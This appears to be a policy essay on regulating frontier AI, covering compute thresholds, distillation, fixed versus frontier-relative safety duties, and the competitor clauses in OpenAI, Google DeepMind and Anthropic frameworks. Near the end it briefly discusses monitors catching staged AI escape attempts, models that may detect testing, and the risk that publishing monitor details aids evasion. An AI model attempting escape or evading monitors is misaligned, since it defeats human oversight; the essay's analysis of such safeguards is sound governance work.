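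The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown how much a developer can do below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took 3.3 × 10^24 operations by Erben and colleagues' formula, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

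Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also keep a model below a compute threshold. A company might use 2 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on the answers of a larger one that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model would fall below both the EU and American thresholds, even if it had learned many of the larger model's abilities. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the answers usually takes far less compute than training the larger model. If the answers came from another company's servers, the developer may not know how much compute was used to generate them.

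*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists further methods: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, or giving a finished model more computing time per question. Out-Law News reports that in 2025 the Commission addressed some of these methods with a separate threshold for companies that modify models, set at a third of 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that uses little compute would fall far below that figure.

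A developer could also report the wrong number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies for their records, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That last check would also flag honest companies with very efficient methods, but the Commission would want to know about them anyway because it can designate their models individually.

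### Whether older models should drop out

A fixed threshold lets a developer know early whether its next model will be covered. Under a moving threshold, the developer also needs a reliable figure for the largest training run so far, which may be a rival's secret. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. However, the threshold can only rise unless the regulator corrects an old estimate, because the largest run to date can only grow. A developer planning a run above the threshold may therefore prepare for duties it ends up not owing, but one planning a run below it will not acquire new duties when the threshold moves.

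The case for keeping older models in scope is harder to dismiss. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025 could still do so after a rival releases a larger one in 2027. Supporters of a moving threshold can answer that the danger from a given ability often falls with time. Security teams fix the flaws that older models can find, and, as Ramakrishnan argues, one more model with a common ability adds little risk. That may be true of hacking, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software fix. Whether an old model has become safe enough to exempt therefore depends on the available defences, which the size of the latest training run does not measure.

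Keeping old models in scope should also add little work. Once a regulator has examined a model and its developer has stopped changing it, the model should need little attention unless something goes wrong. Most of the work comes from new models, for which the two thresholds differ in coverage by a factor of three, not eleven. A regulator could concentrate its testing on new models near the frontier while still collecting incident reports about the rest. An older model would then leave the regime only after tests showed that it no longer added much danger. Kumar and Manning likewise suggest lighter requirements for less risky models as an alternative to excluding them.

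### Who updates the number

Heim and Koessler expect any compute threshold to need regular revision. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because models below the threshold become more capable, but also a reason to raise it, because start-ups and universities begin to cross it and regulators have more developers to oversee. A regulator should raise the threshold if experience shows that the models just above it are harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them. Cheaper chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 operations, without making such a model any more dangerous. Heim and Koessler would have regulators check the threshold at least every couple of months. They think regulators should be free to adjust even a threshold that moves automatically.

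Erben and colleagues want the EU threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, or tying it to the largest training run. They also recommend publishing projected ranges so that developers, whose training runs typically last two to six months, can plan ahead. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026, so the new threshold would already cover more models than intended. New York's threshold looked very high in mid-2025, when Epoch AI had numerical estimates above it for only two models, but the same forecast suggests that it will cover about two dozen when the law takes effect.

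California and the EU update their thresholds differently. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that may change. Heim and Koessler think the Act calls for such changes because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. They read the Act as using a fixed number to identify a group of models that changes over time.

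The Commission has been under pressure to raise the threshold since at least July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The two models from the French company Mistral on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, would fall below a threshold of 10^26. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped write the EU's code of practice on AI risks also wanted a higher threshold.

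In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The Commission does not appear to have changed it since. *Beyond Training*, in September, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), in October, both still give it as 10^25. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but according to the National Law Review, the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The AI Office has since begun enforcement. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with additional ones for developers of models with systemic risk.

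Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption from 23 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, of the 25 for which Epoch AI gives numerical estimates. The Commission could try to keep some of them in scope by designating them individually. But it would have to show that their capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is difficult for an old model that is still dangerous but less capable than newer ones.

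## What covered developers must do: fixed limits and duties that follow the frontier

A law that covers a developer must also specify how safe the developer has to be. A fixed limit is a level of risk, or a particular precaution, that stays the same whatever other companies do. Frontier-relative duties change with the leading developers. A duty to use the state of the art follows what those developers can do, even if few of them do it yet. If the duty is instead to match rivals' actual practice, the standard can fall as well as rise.

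Suppose the best available filter blocks 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, while most developers use filters that block 90%. A fixed limit might require developers to block 95%, while a state-of-the-art duty would require 99% and a duty to match rivals only 90%. If researchers then invented a filter that blocked 99.9%, only the state-of-the-art duty would rise straight away. If most developers switched to cheaper filters that blocked 80%, only the duty to match rivals would fall.

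### Limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might cap how much a model could raise the chance of a cyberattack that did a given amount of damage.

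The main argument for a fixed limit is that a catastrophe does the same harm however careful a company's rivals are. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. A fixed limit also avoids locking in safety measures too early, because the company can choose how to meet it.

A fixed limit on risk partly answers the objection that fixed rules go out of date, because the safeguards needed to meet it change with the model's risk. If a new model is ten times as likely as the old one to cause a catastrophe without safeguards, its safeguards must be ten times as effective to stay within the same limit. A rule requiring a 95% filter adapts less well. It becomes too lax once better filters are common, and may become unattainable if attackers find new ways around filters.

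But a risk limit can also become too lax. Suppose the law accepts a 0.1% chance per year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is $1 billion of expected harm. A new $10 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm. The Hand formula would require the safeguard, but a developer within the limit would not have to adopt it.

Measurement is a bigger problem. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need about 3 million test conversations without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of conversation included in the test. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that strict limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which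 are easier to test. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets both fixed duties and duties that follow the frontier. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they meet the AI Act's requirements, but following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter defines best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as best at the time. The state of the art goes beyond this to the most advanced research, technology and governance. A developer therefore cannot defend an outdated test by showing that its rivals use the same one. METR (2025) likewise reads the chapter as requiring developers to exceed best practice.

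The duty to use state-of-the-art methods applies most clearly when developers test their models, work out how harm could happen, and estimate its likelihood and severity. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer. According to the chapter's introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a developer must use state-of-the-art tests of whether its model helps hackers, but does not always have to use a state-of-the-art filter to stop them.

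These duties continue after release. If better tests cast serious doubt on a developer's conclusion that a model's risks were acceptable, the developer must reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office. Negligence law would judge the original release by what the developer should have known at the time.

Other parts of the European Commission's Code are fixed. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. At a minimum, they must protect their models against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. AI could soon let a smaller group mount the same attack for much less money, so this minimum may need frequent revision. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's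 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The Code does not set a maximum level of risk. Developers may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria. They must justify these criteria, which must normally include measurable levels of capability and a safety margin. Two companies with equally dangerous models could still reach opposite decisions. The AI Office would see both reports and could ask the more lenient company to explain.

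Developers have fewer duties for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The developer picks a "safe reference model" that has had the full assessment or was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. If the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and creates no materially different dangers, its developer does not have to find outside evaluators, update its report every six months or publish a summary. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

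This exemption differs from a duty to match rivals because the comparison is with a model that is supposed to be safe. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to assess it, so it usually cannot choose a rival's closed model. There is some danger of gradual drift, because if each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten gains of 2%, each small enough to disregard, would compound to 22%. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring newer reference models to have undergone the full assessment, which a model given lighter treatment arguably has not.

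A separate exemption does depend on what other companies have released. Developers need not protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing it, and nobody can recall the copies of the stronger model already downloaded. But the exemption makes sense only if the model is weaker in every dangerous respect, because a model that is worse at most tasks might still be better at designing viruses.

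### SB 53 and SB 1047

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. In the framework, they must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they reduce the risks. They must also describe how they take account of recognised standards and industry best practice, but need not adopt any particular practice. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

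A developer breaks this law if it promises six weeks of testing and stops after five, but not if it promises one week and completes it. Developers may also weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives them some reason to promise little. But publication makes weak promises easier to spot, and an injured person can still argue in a negligence case that the framework itself was careless.

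The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to stop their models from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from biological weapons or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer that followed its own safety plan could still have broken the law if the plan was inadequate. For a first violation that caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

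SB 1047 would also have required courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether it was better or worse than the plans for comparably powerful models. That comparison would have been relevant but not conclusive, much as custom is in an ordinary negligence case.

Both texts exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, but other AI models do not count as another source. For example, a developer would not be responsible under these rules if its model repeated dangerous instructions from a textbook, but the exclusion would not apply if the only other source was a rival's model.

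### Competitor clauses

Large developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The voluntary frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let some safety decisions depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, applies if another company develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area such as hacking, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then relax its own safeguards in that area if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other company's, and share evidence that they are.

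Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. It is easy to stay more protective than a careless rival. If OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be ahead. The condition about overall risk is the only real protection against such a drop, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement, because the company's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

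OpenAI may have changed the clause since. It expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, and in August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework for Californian and EU law, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, may be harder for a regulator to enforce.

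Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires no special trigger for comparing Google's models with others. When a model reaches a level of ability that criminals could misuse, Google considers how capable and how well protected other public models are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google does not promise to disclose when it relies on this reasoning, or to stay ahead of its rivals. It can also treat its protection against theft as adequate if that protection matches what other companies use for similar models. If every company did this, each could cite the others and none would have a reason to improve.

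Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, partly because its competitors were not slowing down. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

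Anthropic's extra procedures apply when it considers the industry's overall risk high but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with theirs, and explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Other clauses in the policy raise the standard. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

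### Does only the added risk matter?

These clauses assume that a company's responsibility depends at least partly on how much it adds to the risk others already cause. The table tests this assumption with five companies. In the accident column, each model without safeguards has a separate 1% chance per year of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. In the misuse column, criminals have a 5% chance of causing one if they can get any model without safeguards, and having more such models to choose from does not raise that chance.

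| Companies without safeguards | Yearly chance of catastrophe by accident | Yearly chance of catastrophe by misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |

Rivals' carelessness does not excuse a company's own carelessness about accidents, because the company adds almost the same risk either way. The fifth company adds 0.96 percentage points of risk if the other four are careless and 1 point if they are careful. Each company could call its own contribution small, but if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, five careless companies together cause $49 billion of expected harm a year.

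With misuse, the fifth company really does add no risk. But each of the other four can say the same, so all five excuse themselves and the 5% risk remains. If safeguards cost each company $100 million a year, all five together could spend $500 million to prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but one acting alone would spend $100 million and prevent none.

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind also says that some safeguards work well only if the whole industry adopts them. This is a good argument for a law that binds all five companies, but a weaker one for letting one company relax its safeguards, because the others could then cite that company to justify relaxing theirs. Weakening a model's safeguards would also add some risk even if a less safe model existed, because some criminals would use whichever model they already had access to.

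When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it lists rivals' models as a factor for misuse, but not for the risk that a model might automate AI research or act against human wishes. This roughly matches the difference between the two columns. OpenAI's clause covers every area the company tracks, including AI that improves itself, even though a rival's loss of control over such a model would not make OpenAI's own model any safer.

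Anthropic also argues that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This may be true, but any company can think of itself as careful, so someone outside the company should judge whether its continued work makes the world safer.

A fixed limit on each company does not by itself keep the total risk low either. Five companies that each stayed within a 1% limit could together create a total risk of 4.9%. To keep the total below 2%, each would have to stay below about 0.4%, or about 0.2% if there were ten companies. A regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, as it might divide a pollution cap among factories.

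### A fixed floor with a rising standard above it

A law could combine fixed minimum requirements with a duty to adopt better practices once someone has proved that they work. The minimum requirements would be a limit on risk or a set of safeguards, and they would apply in full even if a developer's rivals did less. The duty to adopt better practices would keep the standard of care from going out of date.

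Anthropic's "general upleveling" promise resembles a duty that follows the frontier. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and that it could introduce the same safeguard at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed the competitor's standard. It will not necessarily delay a release to do so. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it can amend the policy. A legal duty would need a deadline and someone outside the company to judge the evidence.

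Suppose one company develops a better system for monitoring AI agents during tests. It misses 10 of 100 staged escape attempts, while the usual monitor misses 40. If missed escapes cause $100 million of expected harm a year with the usual monitor, the better one cuts that to $25 million. Preventing $75 million of harm would justify a cost of $20 million. For a company whose agents could do only a tenth as much damage, the better monitor would prevent $7.5 million of harm and would not be worth its cost. The duty should therefore apply only to models above a stated level of capability.

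Before calling the monitor proven, a certifier would want to see it work on other companies' models without too many false alarms. Staged escapes may also be easier to catch than real ones, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested. Other developers would need enough information to copy the monitor, but publishing every detail could help people evade it, so the inventor could share the details confidentially with those developers and the certifier.

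Leading developers know the most about safety methods, but they have a financial interest in which ones become compulsory. Under the European Commission's Code, best practice depends on what developers accept, so companies that do not want to pay for a new method could keep it from becoming best practice by not accepting it. A court usually rules only after someone has been harmed, and mostly hears evidence about one company. The AI Office can compare reports from every developer that follows the Code, though its small safety team would need more staff to test the methods itself. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review developers' safety arguments until governments do, but notes that outside review of its risk reports is still experimental and that no well-established organisations exist to do it.

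Regulators could set the floor, which depends on the political question of how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to answer it. A separate, independent institute could certify the better practices, much as NICE assesses medical technology. It would answer technical questions, such as whether one monitor catches more escapes than another. It could publish its evidence, give developers perhaps six months to comply, and accept other methods that worked at least as well. It would also have to recheck its decisions and withdraw any that later evidence contradicted. Otherwise developers could be stuck with a precaution of doubtful value, as American hospitals are with electronic fetal monitoring.
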